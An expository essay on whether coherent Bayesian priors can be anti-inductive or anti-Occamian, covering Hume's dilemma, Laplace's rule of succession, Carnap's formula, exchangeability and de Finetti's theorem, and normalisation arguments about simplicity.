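# Anti-inductive and anti-Occamian priors: can a reasoner coherently trust a prior that rejects induction?

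## Hume's problem and what a prior is

Induction is reasoning from what someone has observed to what they have not, as when people conclude that the next loaf of bread will nourish them because past loaves have. An anti-inductive reasoner takes each nourishing loaf as evidence against the next one nourishing. An anti-Occamian reasoner reverses Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, and gives more credence to complicated ones. Hardly anyone reasons like this on purpose (gamblers who think that red is "due" after a run of black come closest) or thinks it would be a good idea. Saying what is wrong with it is harder than it looks, because of an argument that the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1739 and restated in 1748.

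### Hume's dilemma

The shorter version of the argument is in Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of the *Enquiry* of 1748. It starts from two propositions: that bread of a certain appearance has always nourished people, and that similar bread will go on doing so. Hume grants that people infer the second from the first, and is even willing to grant that they do so justly, but he asks what reasoning connects the two. The inference seems to need a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which commentators call the uniformity principle. Hume recognises only two kinds of argument that could be given for this principle.

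A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in arithmetic or geometry, establishes its conclusion by showing that denying it is contradictory. No such argument can establish that nature is uniform, because we can conceive of a change in its course. Something that otherwise resembles snow could fall from the clouds and taste of salt or feel like fire. Trees could flourish in December and decay in June. These things do not happen, but we can suppose without contradiction that they will start tomorrow.

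A probable argument reasons from experience to some matter of fact. Every such argument already supposes that the future will conform to the past, so using one to support that supposition is, in Hume's words, "evidently going in a circle". The obvious argument for induction, that it has worked well so far, is circular in this way.

Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* breaks Hume's argument into numbered premises, which makes it easier to see which ones people reject. Neither kind of argument establishes the uniformity principle, so there is no argument for it, and therefore no chain of reasoning leads from observations of past bread to conclusions about future bread. Concluding that induction is unjustified takes one more premise, that an inference without such a chain has no justification. Some philosophers reject that premise, and some readers of Hume think he never drew the sceptical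 conclusion. Hume attributes the inference to custom. After often seeing flame together with heat, the mind comes to expect heat from the next flame.

Custom explains why people expect patterns to continue, but it doesn't justify that expectation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century took Hume to have raised a sceptical problem about induction, and Cambridge philosophers, including Bertrand Russell and C. D. Broad, separated the question of justification from the question of why people reason inductively. Karl Popper later illustrated the difference with Russell's example of someone whose habits of thought are not inductive. If induction rests only on habit, we can say only that most people think differently from this person. An anti-inductive reasoner is a more precisely specified version of such a person,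 usually described using probability theory.

### Probability as a way out

Hume's argument about demonstration rules out a proof that the next loaf will nourish, but not obviously a proof that it probably will. Many people have hoped to find a proof of the second kind in the mathematics of probability.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses, or to sequences of observations, before seeing any evidence. It is *coherent* if it obeys the axioms of probability: no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible things is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. A coherent prior need not be reasonable or accurate, so someone can be coherent and wrong about nearly everything.

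When evidence E arrives, the reasoner *conditionalises*, which means replacing the old probability of each hypothesis H with its probability given E. Bayes' rule supplies the number:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace works through a small example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). An urn holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, getting white both times. This rules out two black balls. If the urn holds one ball of each colour, the probability of drawing two whites was 1/4. If both balls are white, it was 1. Laplace gives these two hypotheses equal prior probability, so their probabilities after the draws are in the ratio 1/4 to 1, which makes them 1/5 and 4/5. The probability that a third draw is white is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

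The same method with an unknown proportion in place of two balls gives the most famous formula in the subject, the rule of succession. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, sets out what it assumes: each trial succeeds with the same unknown chance p, independently of the others, and the reasoner regards every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n trials, the weight on each value of p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The probability of success on the next trial is the average of p under those weights, and the integrals work out to

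(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession works as if the reasoner had seen one extra success and one extra failure before starting. Ninety white balls in a hundred draws give a probability of 91/102, about 0.89, that the next ball is white. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, counting 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. People have made fun of this ever since, usually leaving out the next sentence, in which Laplace adds that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

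The rule of succession is an attractive reply to Hume. He had asked what process of reasoning could draw a conclusion from a hundred instances that it does not draw from one, when the hundred are no different from the one. The rule does this by giving another success a probability of 2/3 after one success and 101/102 after a hundred. Zabell thinks Thomas Bayes, the English clergyman who first worked out the underlying method, may have had Hume in mind. One of Bayes's notebooks contains a proof of one of the key results between entries dated July 1746 and December 1749, and Hume's *Enquiry* came out in 1748. The timing is suggestive, but it is not evidence of what Bayes was reading.

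### Where the problem went

The calculation is pure mathematics, so it can look as if Laplace had found a demonstrative argument for a probable conclusion after all. Whether he had depends on what went into it. By definition, the probability of a future observation F given evidence E is

P(F | E) = P(E and F) / P(E)

and both numbers on the right belong to the prior. A reasoner who conditionalises has therefore settled, before looking at anything, what each possible body of evidence will teach. Observation determines which of these lessons the reasoner ends up with, and that is all it determines.

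Two tosses of a coin are enough to show how much this leaves open. A prior over two tosses is just four numbers that add up to 1. Here are three such priors, with H for heads and T for tails:

| Prior | HH | HT | TH | TT | Heads on toss 2, given heads on toss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Neutral | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Anti-inductive | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

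The top row is Laplace's rule. All three priors satisfy the probability axioms and give the first toss a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and their holders update by the same rule. The priors differ in how seeing a head affects the probability of heads on the next toss. On an *inductive* prior, seeing an outcome makes it more probable next time. On a *neutral* prior, past outcomes make no difference to the next one. On an *anti-inductive* prior, seeing an outcome makes it less probable next time.

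Ordinary reasoners can also make anti-inductive predictions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday case in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Nine balls are drawn from an urn, three red and six white. By Laplace's rule, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. But someone who knows that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, and that nobody is putting them back, will work out that seven red and four white remain, so the probability is 7/11. Given that knowledge, 7/11 is correct. The problem arises when someone reasons this way about the whole world without any such knowledge.

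Hume's dilemma now applies to the choice of prior. The axioms are the demonstrative part, and they do not favour any row of the table. Experience cannot settle which row to use either, because a reasoner learns from experience only by conditionalising, which already requires a prior. Henderson concludes that the empirical assumptions may enter precisely through the choice of prior. On that view, probability theory makes clear what relying on the uniformity principle amounts to, but does not prove the principle.

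Subjectivists, following Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, hold that the probability rules are the only constraints on a prior, so no coherent prior is unreasonable in advance of evidence. Colin Howson's "logical solution", which Henderson also describes, is similar. Howson treats conditionalisation as a kind of logic, which ensures that conclusions follow from premises but doesn't supply the premises, including the prior. On this view, induction is justified given inductive assumptions. That is true, but an anti-inductive reasoner can equally say that anti-induction is justified given anti-inductive assumptions.

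The other attitude is that some priors are right before any evidence. Laplace appealed to the principle of indifference, on which hypotheses get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The difficulty is that the principle gives different answers depending on which cases are treated as equally likely. In his two-ball urn example, Laplace treated "one of each" and "both white" as equally likely. If each *ball* is instead equally likely to be white or black, independently of the other, then "one of each" starts out twice as probable as "both white", and the probability that the third draw is white drops from 9/10 to 5/6. Henderson reports that most philosophers have given up looking for an a priori argument (one that does not appeal to observation) that would single out a prior.

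### Two unusual priors and three questions

Yudkowsky's essay is also the source of the name "anti-Occamian". It describes possible minds with "anti-Occamian and anti-Laplacian priors", on which simpler theories are less likely to be correct and frequent events are less likely to recur. "Anti-Laplacian" is his term for what this report calls an anti-inductive prior. A companion essay from the same summer, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), describes two reasoners who obey Bayes' rule and see four red balls and one white. One gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red, and the other gives it 2/7. Philosophers more often call the second sort of reasoner "counter-inductive". Paul Feyerabend used "counterinduction" for a different idea, the practice of inventing theories that clash with accepted results in order to test those results.

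The two priors are easy to confuse because "expect the unexpected" seems to describe both, but a prior can be anti-inductive without being anti-Occamian. Suppose someone is sure that a coin will alternate strictly between heads and tails but does not know which comes first. Each head makes this person certain that the next toss will be tails, which is as anti-inductive as possible, yet strict alternation is a very simple hypothesis. Anti-Occamian priors concern how complicated a hypothesis is, which depends on the language used to state it, as Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" illustrates.

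The finite version of Laplace's rule shows why simplicity needs separate treatment. Zabell traces it to a 1799 paper by Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, which Broad's better-known 1918 derivation unknowingly repeated. An urn holds N balls, every possible number of black balls is equally likely, and the first m balls drawn, without replacement, are all black. The next ball is black with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2), as in Laplace's rule, but the probability that all N are black is only (m + 1)/(N + 1). After a hundred black balls from an urn of a million, the next ball is almost certainly black, yet the simple law "every ball in the urn is black" has a probability of about one in ten thousand. Broad's contemporaries saw this as a serious setback for Laplace's programme. Anyone who wants modest evidence to make a simple law probable has to give that law extra prior probability. An anti-Occamian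 reasoner gives the extra probability to complicated laws instead.

We can ask three different questions about a reasoner of either kind, and arguments on the subject often shift from one to another.

Whether the prior is coherent is a mathematical question. The table shows that the anti-inductive prior is coherent for two tosses. The question is harder when the sequence of observations has no end, or when there are infinitely many hypotheses whose probabilities must still add up to 1.

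A reasoner with an anti-inductive or anti-Occamian prior uses that same prior to judge whether to trust it. This includes estimating how well its forecasts are likely to do and interpreting the forecasts that have already failed. The reasoner therefore may not conclude that the prior is unreliable.

The remaining test is whether anything is wrong with the prior, because a prior could pass the other two and still be a terrible guide to the world. People who bet on patterns breaking have mostly lost, but using that record against an anti-inductive prior assumes that past failure predicts future failure. An anti-inductive reasoner instead expects a method that has always failed to start working.

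## Anti-inductive priors: which ones are coherent

A coherent prior can be anti-inductive even over an endless sequence of observations, but only if the probability it gives a sequence depends on the order of the outcomes. If that probability depends only on how many times each outcome occurs, the prior can be anti-inductive only over a finite number of observations.

### Three inequalities

The philosopher Michael Huemer lays out the options in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. A process that nobody understands produces either outcome A or outcome B on every trial. Let Aᵢ₊₁ mean that A happens on trial i + 1, and let Uᵢ mean that A happened on all of the first i trials. The run of As can bear on the next trial in three ways:

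- Inductive: P(Aᵢ₊₁ | Uᵢ) > P(Aᵢ₊₁)
- Neutral: P(Aᵢ₊₁ | Uᵢ) = P(Aᵢ₊₁)
- Anti-inductive: P(Aᵢ₊₁ | Uᵢ) < P(Aᵢ₊₁)

Huemer wants to defend induction against both the anti-inductive view and the neutral view, which he calls "skepticism", but he grants that both views are coherent. He argues that objective chances obey the same axioms as degrees of belief, so if some physical set-up could have chances that satisfy one of these inequalities, a prior that satisfies it is coherent.

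A fair coin illustrates the neutral prior. After fifty heads in a row, the chance of another head is still 1/2. Huemer illustrates the anti-inductive prior with Russian roulette, played without spinning the cylinder again between pulls. With one bullet in six chambers, each pull has a 5/6 chance of being harmless, judged before the game starts. After one harmless pull, the chance that the next is harmless falls to 4/5, after two to 3/4, and after five to 0.

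Huemer suspects that nobody has proposed a general anti-inductive prior, though he adds in a footnote that Karl Popper and David Miller came close in 1983. The revolver example shows only that a prior can be anti-inductive and coherent for six trials, because the revolver has six chambers. The inequalities also apply to one length of run at a time, so a prior could be inductive after 99 trials and anti-inductive after 100.

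### An urn with ten balls

Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them out one by one without putting any back. A reasoner who knows this starts by giving red a probability of 1/2. After one red ball, four of the remaining nine are red, so the probability drops to 4/9. Here is how it goes on if every draw is red, next to Laplace's rule of succession and a coin known to be fair:

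| Reds in a row so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ten-ball urn | 1/2 | 4/9 | 3/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0 |

These look like three unrelated ways of predicting, but a single formula produces all of them. It comes from Rudolf Carnap, the logician who spent much of his last thirty years trying to build a logic of induction. (The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had got there first, and few people noticed.) If the reasoner treats the two colours alike and has seen s reds in n draws, the probability that the next ball is red is

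(s + L/2) / (n + L)

We can think of L as the number of imaginary draws, half of them red, that the reasoner adds to the real ones. Laplace's rule has L = 2. As L grows, the real draws affect the probability less, and in the limit it stays at 1/2 whatever is drawn, as with the fair coin. Carnap's methods all have positive L. But if L = −10, the formula becomes (s − 5)/(n − 10), or equivalently (5 − s)/(10 − n), which is the number of reds left in the urn divided by the number of balls left.

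Minus ten imaginary draws are hard to picture, so it helps to rewrite the formula as a weighted average of the observed frequency, s/n, and the starting probability, 1/2. The weight on the observed frequency is n/(n + L), and the weight on 1/2 is L/(n + L). After four reds in a row, Laplace's rule gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so the probability that the next draw is red is 5/6. With L = −10, the weights are −2/3 and 5/3, and the probability is 1/6. Because the weight on the observed frequency is negative, the anti-inductive reasoner treats each red as evidence against another red.

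This formula works for ten draws. After the tenth, s − 5 and n − 10 are both zero, so the formula has no value. It would fail sooner if the first six draws could all be red, because the "probability" that the next is red would then be −1/4. The reasoner avoids this only by being certain that there are exactly five reds.

A few general assumptions about a prior leave few alternatives to Carnap's formula. *W.E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (Zabell, 1984) fills the gaps in Johnson's proof of this. Suppose the order of the outcomes is irrelevant, every sequence has nonzero probability, and the probability of each outcome on the next trial depends only on how often it has come up and on the number of trials. (With only two possible outcomes, this dependence must also be linear.) Then either the trials are independent, as with the fair coin, or a general version of Carnap's formula holds,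 with imaginary counts that are all positive or all negative. Zabell's example of the negative case is drawing without replacement, where each count equals minus the number of balls of that colour. Zabell rules out negative counts for endless sequences because they require n + L to stay below zero, and n eventually exceeds any fixed number.

### Why the urn has to run out

The same limit holds for any *exchangeable* prior, even one that doesn't follow Carnap's formula. A prior is exchangeable if the probability of a sequence depends only on how many times each outcome occurs, not on the order. For example, the ten-ball urn is exchangeable because red-red-white has probability 5/10 × 4/9 × 5/8, red-white-red has the same probability, 5/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, and the same holds for any other reordering.

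Score each red ball 1 and each white ball 0. Let v be the variance of a single score and c the covariance of two of them, which is negative when a red on one draw makes a red on the other less likely. On an exchangeable prior every pair has the same covariance, so the variance of the total over n draws is

nv + n(n − 1)c

A variance cannot be negative, and rearranging gives

c ≥ −v/(n − 1)

In the ten-ball urn, v is 1/4 and c is 1/2 × 4/9 − 1/4, or −1/36. This equals −v/9, the lowest value the inequality allows, because the total is always five and so has zero variance. No exchangeable prior over ten draws that starts at 1/2 can lower the probability of red after a first red by more than this one does.

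As n grows, the permitted covariance shrinks towards zero. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, point out that a correlation of only −0.01 limits the sequence to about a hundred terms. If a reasoner starts with a probability of 1/2 for red, one red can lower it to no less than 1/2 − 1/(2(n − 1)). Someone who wants it to fall to 1/3, as in the anti-inductive prior over two coin tosses, can make at most four observations. That prior matches drawing without replacement from an urn with two balls of each kind, or L = −4 in Carnap's formula. For someone who expects a million observations, the first red can lower the probability from 0.5 to no less than 0.4999995.

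O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, shows that for priors of Carnap's kind with L positive, the correlation between any two outcomes is 1/(1 + L), so it is 1/3 for Laplace's rule. Putting L = −10 into the same expression gives −1/9, which is correct for the urn. A stronger anti-inductive tendency therefore requires a negative L closer to zero, which allows fewer draws because they run out when n reaches −L.

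An exchangeable anti-inductive reasoner must be surer of the final count than someone who knows that a coin is fair, because the covariance is negative exactly when the variance of the total is below the fair coin's. Over ten draws or tosses, that variance is 2.5 for a fair coin, 10 on Laplace's prior and 0 for the ten-ball urn. The reasoner expects fewer reds after seeing one because they believe the supply is nearly fixed. Such confidence is sensible for someone who watched the urn being filled, but strange for someone who has only just started observing the world.

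The limit is tightest at the beginning. Once the reasoner has seen some of the draws, the rest are still exchangeable but fewer remain, so c can be further below zero. This is how the probability in the urn example can fall from 4/9 to 0.

Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, note that a reasoner cannot add another draw to an urn drawn to exhaustion and keep the draws exchangeable. Suppose the reasoner adds an eleventh draw to the ten-ball urn. If order is irrelevant, any ten of the eleven draws must contain exactly five reds. Leaving out any one draw must therefore leave the same number of reds, which is possible only if all eleven are the same colour. But then any ten of them would contain either no reds or ten, rather than five.

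In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the inequality must hold for every n. Any negative c violates it when n is large enough, so c must be zero or positive.

### De Finetti's theorem and instantial relevance

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a stronger result in 1931, which describes every exchangeable prior over an endless sequence. Imagine a bag of coins with different biases. Someone takes one coin out of the bag, without letting the reasoner see which, and tosses it for ever. De Finetti's theorem is that any exchangeable prior over an endless sequence of two outcomes gives the same probabilities as some bag of this kind. In symbols, the probability of a particular sequence with h heads in n tosses is

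∫ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(p)

where p is the bias of a coin and μ gives the share of each bias in the bag. The prior is a *mixture*, a weighted average of the probabilities for each coin. Laplace's prior corresponds to a bag with every bias equally represented, and the neutral prior to a bag of fair coins. The reasoner doesn't have to believe in a bag, or in objective chances. If the order of the outcomes makes no difference to the reasoner's probabilities, those probabilities behave as if there were one.

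For a finite sequence the bag contains urns instead, as Zabell explains in *The Rule of Succession*. Over ten draws there are eleven possible urns, with anything from no reds to ten, and an exchangeable prior amounts to picking one of them at random and emptying it. Laplace's prior gives all eleven the same weight. The ten-ball reasoner puts all the weight on one urn. De Finetti found a rule of succession that covers every case. If w(k) is the prior probability of k successes in n + 1 trials, then after s successes and f failures in n trials the probability of another success is

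(s + 1) / (n + 2 + (f + 1)(w(s)/w(s + 1) − 1))

When w(s) and w(s + 1) are equal, this formula reduces to Laplace's rule. For the ten-ball urn after one red, w(1) is 5/9 and w(2) is 2/9, so the probability that the next ball is red is 4/9. The logician John Venn had attacked Laplace's rule with examples in which past successes make another success less likely, and de Finetti's version covers these cases.

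Kerns and Székely use an urn with one red ball and one white ball, drawn without replacement, to show that an urn can produce probabilities that no bag of coins can match. Two reds have probability zero, so every coin in the bag would have to land white each time, but two whites also have probability zero, so every coin would have to land red each time. A mixture of coins can reproduce the urn's probabilities if we allow negative weights, with 2 on a fair coin and −1/2 on each of two coins, one that always lands red and one that always lands white. Kerns and Székely prove that some such signed mixture exists for every finite exchangeable sequence, but negative weights cannot be the proportions of coins in a bag.

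Once the prior is a mixture of coins, it follows quickly that it cannot be anti-inductive. Write E for an average over the bag. The probability of red on one draw is E(p), and the probability of red on two draws is E(p²). By the definition of conditional probability,

P(red next | red) = E(p²) / E(p)

The variance of p, E(p²) − E(p)², is never negative, so E(p²) is at least E(p)². The fraction E(p²)/E(p) is therefore at least E(p), the probability that red had to begin with. For Laplace's prior, E(p) is 1/2 and E(p²) is 1/3, which gives the familiar 2/3. The fraction equals E(p) only when p has no variance, meaning the reasoner is already certain of the bias and has nothing to learn from the draws.

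The argument still works after other evidence, which changes the weights on the coins but leaves the remaining draws an infinite exchangeable sequence. One more red can therefore never make the next red less probable. Applying this to each draw in a run shows that Huemer's anti-inductive inequality fails for runs of every length.

Philosophers call this result the principle of instantial relevance. Carnap listed it as a separate axiom alongside exchangeability, according to de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015) in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*. Haim Gaifman showed that the axiom was redundant by deriving it from de Finetti's theorem, in the chapter after Jürgen Humburg's *The Principle of Instantial Relevance* in a 1971 collection. Hill and Paris (2013), in *The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity*, say they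 know of no elementary proof. The argument from the variance of the total looks like one, since it needs no integrals and also applies to the rest of the sequence after some evidence has been observed.

### Priors on which order matters

None of this applies to a prior that is not exchangeable. Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*. Someone starts out fairly confident, for no reason, that the first 100 ravens they see will be black and that the next will be white. They see 100 black ravens, conditionalise, and are confident that the next one is white, all without breaking any rule of probability.

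Schwarz doesn't give numbers, so suppose this person assigns probability 1/2 to "100 black, then one white" and distributes the other half according to Laplace's rule. At the start, the next raven is black with probability 3/4. Each black raven raises this probability, which reaches 0.9999 after 99 of them, then falls to about 0.01 after the hundredth. For the first 99 ravens, this person appears to trust induction, and an observer couldn't tell from their predictions that the drop was coming. The prior is far from exchangeable, since 100 black ravens followed by a white one has a probability of just over 1/2, while a white raven followed by 100 black ones has a probability of about 1 in 20,600.

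Schwarz asks whether all counter-inductive priors are non-exchangeable, and leaves the question open. They are for infinite sequences, by instantial relevance, but not for finite ones, where the ten-ball urn is a counterexample. Schwarz also asks whether all non-exchangeable priors are counter-inductive, and they are not. Someone who thinks that the weather repeats itself nine days out of ten gives "wet, wet, dry" a higher probability than "wet, dry, wet", so their prior is not exchangeable, but a wet day still makes them expect another.

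The raven prior predicts a single break in a pattern. It is also possible to be anti-inductive at every step and for ever, and another urn shows how. It starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and adds a new ball of the *other* colour. Every red makes the urn whiter, and the urn never runs out because it keeps getting fuller. After n draws, w of them white, the chance of red is

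(w + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule with the colours swapped. After four reds and one white, it gives red a 2/7 chance on the next draw, as does the second reasoner in Yudkowsky's example. After i reds in a row, the chance of another is 1/(i + 2), whereas before any draws the chance of red on any given draw is 1/2 by symmetry. Huemer's anti-inductive inequality therefore holds for a run of any length. The urn is a possible physical process, so the prior is coherent by Huemer's own method.

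The anti-inductive prior has to give up exchangeability, as three draws from the urn show. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball, and each drawn ball goes back with a new ball of the opposite color. Red-red-white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8, while red-white-red has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, although both contain two reds and one white. If the new ball instead always matches the one drawn, the urn follows Laplace's rule exactly, and both sequences have probability 1/12.

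This urn is one case of a general result. If we assign any probability between 0 and 1 to red after each possible history of draws, and multiply the probabilities along each sequence, the result satisfies the probability axioms. Coherence therefore permits any forecast after any history. It excludes only certain combinations of forecasts with other commitments. Here, a reasoner can coherently combine any two of the following, but not all three: being anti-inductive, ignoring the order of observations, and allowing for endless observations.

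### Must a reasoner ignore order?

Zabell credits de Finetti with a "coherence explanation of induction", and regards it as a rare case in which a direct attack solved a deep philosophical problem. If people judge past and future observations to be exchangeable, they must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to resemble past ones. Whether this argument obliges them to reason inductively therefore depends on whether they have to judge the observations exchangeable.

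Carnap, in his early work, thought rationality requires someone with no evidence about the order of outcomes to treat all orders alike. De Finetti disagreed, as Huttegger (2016) explains in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*. For de Finetti, treating all orders alike, or exchangeability, is a personal judgement about how a situation is structured, and it draws on knowledge rather than ignorance. Inductive predictions are then justified only relative to that judgement. Someone who makes it and still predicts anti-inductively forever is inconsistent, but someone who never makes it can predict that way without inconsistency.

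I think de Finetti's view is the right one about coherence, even if Carnap turns out to be right about rationality.

 The axioms contain nothing about order, and the urn that fills up with the other colour satisfies all of them.

Schwarz presses the same point against the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who with the statistician Persi Diaconis presents de Finetti's theorem as a solution to Hume's problem. Skyrms replies that the theorem has versions for weaker symmetries than exchangeability, such as Markov exchangeability, which lets each outcome depend on the one before. As long as a prior has some such symmetry, anyone who holds it will expect some kind of past frequency to continue. But the frequency need not be one we would call inductive. Someone can learn from experience that red usually follows white and white usually follows red, and so expect each colour not to repeat. The symmetry might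 also hold only for gerrymandered "grue-like" colours. Schwarz concludes that with this answer Skyrms gives up on explaining why the person who expects a white raven is irrational, and that the answer amounts to inductive scepticism.

Schwarz offers one practical reason for a prior to have some symmetry. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of a thousand black or white ravens, and nobody can store a separate probability for each. With an exchangeable prior, a few numbers are enough. This may help explain why people reason as they do, but it gives induction no advantage over its opposite. A reasoner has to remember how many reds and how many whites have come up, whether they follow Laplace's rule or the same rule with the colours swapped.

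## Anti-Occamian priors and the language in which simplicity is measured

A coherent prior over infinitely many hypotheses cannot keep giving more probability to more complicated ones forever, but it can do so for the first million, or for as many as anyone will ever think of. Whether we should call such a prior anti-Occamian depends on the language we write the hypotheses in.

### The normalisation argument

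Suppose that we can write each hypothesis as a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, that no two hypotheses can both be true, and that the complexity of a hypothesis is its length. If a hypothesis H has a probability of 0.01%, at most 9,999 others can be at least as probable as H, because 10,001 hypotheses that probable would have a total probability above 1. Since there are finitely many of these rivals, they have a maximum length. If that is 40 symbols, every other hypothesis longer than 40 symbols is less probable than H.

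The same reasoning works for any positive probability p. No more than 1/p hypotheses can have a probability of p or higher, so beyond some length every hypothesis has a probability below p. If probability kept rising with complexity, infinitely many hypotheses would be more probable than H, which is impossible. The hypotheses can't all be equally probable either, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities also add up to more than 1.

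By contrast, a prior that keeps *falling* with complexity can sum to exactly 1, for example by giving the simplest hypothesis 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. This order can't be reversed because there is no most complicated hypothesis to start from. Only finitely many hypotheses are simpler than any given one, while infinitely many are more complicated.

The argument works for any measure of complexity, not just length, as long as only finitely many hypotheses have each level of complexity. It does not cover Laplace's unknown chance p, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Most of these values have no finite description. Laplace could treat them all alike because they form a continuum, in which each exact value has probability zero and only ranges of values have positive probability.

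### A disputed proof of Occam's razor

A contributor called Unknowns made a version of this argument in *A Proof of Occam's Razor* (2010), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that Yudkowsky founded. Unknowns averaged the probabilities of the hypotheses at each level of complexity and showed that, beyond some level, every average is lower than the simplest level's. Unknowns called this a proof that simpler hypotheses are more probable "on average" and, after complaints about that phrase, added the clearer claim that probability goes to zero as complexity goes to infinity.

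The best replies accepted the mathematics and questioned its relevance to Occam's razor. One commenter pointed out that the proof uses almost nothing about complexity, so it also works for an invented property, "flubbity". The flubbity of a hypothesis is 1,000,000 minus its complexity if its complexity is below a million, and equal to its complexity otherwise. Only finitely many hypotheses have each level of flubbity, so the same proof establishes a Flubby Razor, on which less flubby hypotheses are more probable on average. Among hypotheses with a complexity below a million, the Flubby Razor favors the more complicated ones.

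The commenter Unknowns replied that having many razors is partly a virtue, because people do use different ones. Someone who finds a human-shaped footprint in the mud concludes that a person made it. But a full mathematical description of a person is enormous, so by that measure "wind and weather did it" should be the simpler explanation. Another commenter answered that this inference needs no second razor, because we already have overwhelming evidence that billions of people live on the planet and leave footprints like that. This seems right, and it removes most of the support for the idea that experience has taught us to use different razors.

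Unknowns also wanted a theorem that would hold for every logically consistent prior, and conceded that such a prior can give 99% to a single hypothesis with a complexity of 1,000,000 and spread the remaining 1% over all the others. Because every coherent prior satisfies the theorem, it rules out only an impossible kind of anti-Occamian prior and cannot help anyone choose between coherent ones.

The possible kinds are easy to construct. For example, a prior could give the nth simplest hypothesis a probability proportional to n for the first million hypotheses, so that probability rises with complexity and the millionth is a million times as probable as the first. These hypotheses could have 99% of the probability between them, with the last 1% divided among all the rest in any way that adds up. The same method works for any finite number of hypotheses. One commenter suggested that physics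 limits how complicated a hypothesis any being in our universe could entertain. The normalisation argument doesn't guarantee that the decline in probability starts before that limit.

The decline can also be very slow. If the nth hypothesis in the list has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), the total is again exactly 1, but the 1,001st hypothesis is only 0.2% less probable than the 1,000th. With the halving prior it would be 50% less probable. Both priors favour simplicity throughout the list, but under the slow one, neighbouring hypotheses far down the list are almost equally probable.

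### One complicated hypothesis or all of them together

Someone with a thoroughly Occamian prior can still believe that the truth is probably complicated. There are more long strings than short ones, so the long ones together can have most of the probability even when each has very little.

Suppose the hypotheses are strings of binary digits with lengths from 1 to 20, and each extra digit cuts a hypothesis's probability by a third. Any hypothesis is then more probable than any longer one. But each extra digit also doubles the number of hypotheses, so the total probability at each length rises by a third, and lengths from 11 to 20 together get about 95% of the probability. Someone with this prior will prefer the shorter of any two hypotheses and still strongly expect the true one to have more than ten digits. An anti-Occamian prior reverses the comparison between individual hypotheses, which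 is a much stronger commitment than expecting the true hypothesis to be long.

Because there are infinitely many lengths, the total probability of all strings of a given length must approach zero as the length grows. There are 2ᵏ binary strings of length k, so their average probability must shrink faster than 1/2ᵏ. An individual string can still be much more probable than the average, like the million-digit string with probability 99%.

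Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor*, uses the large number of complicated hypotheses to argue for simplicity. The central claim is that if we consider all intelligible scientific models of ever-higher complexity "democratically", their most common predictions agree with those of the simplest models. A rough count makes this plausible. Suppose the models are 100-bit computer programs, which can end in unused bits. A rule that needs only 10 bits then appears in 2⁹⁰ programs, each with different padding. A rule that needs 60 bits appears in only 2⁴⁰, about a quadrillionth as many.

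This counting is a problem for someone who favours long descriptions, but much less so for someone who favours hypotheses whose *shortest* description is long. The second person can treat all the padded copies of a simple hypothesis as one hypothesis and give it very little probability.

### Probability zero for everything

The normalisation argument has to start with a hypothesis that has positive probability. Countable additivity guarantees that there is one. It is the axiom that, for an infinite list of incompatible hypotheses, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their individual probabilities. If every hypothesis on the list had probability zero, the sum would be zero, when it should be 1.

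The addition rule for finitely many incompatible hypotheses is weaker than the rule for infinitely many. A prior can satisfy it while giving each hypothesis probability zero and giving probability one to the claim that some hypothesis is true. Someone with such a "merely finitely additive" prior is sure that the truth is more complicated than any given level, because only finitely many hypotheses lie at or below that level and their probabilities add up to zero.

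That is about as anti-Occamian as anyone could be, but no complicated hypothesis is more probable than any simple one, since they all have probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by other numbers, so no evidence with positive probability can raise that probability above zero. This person can never learn which hypothesis is true, even if they are right that it is complicated.

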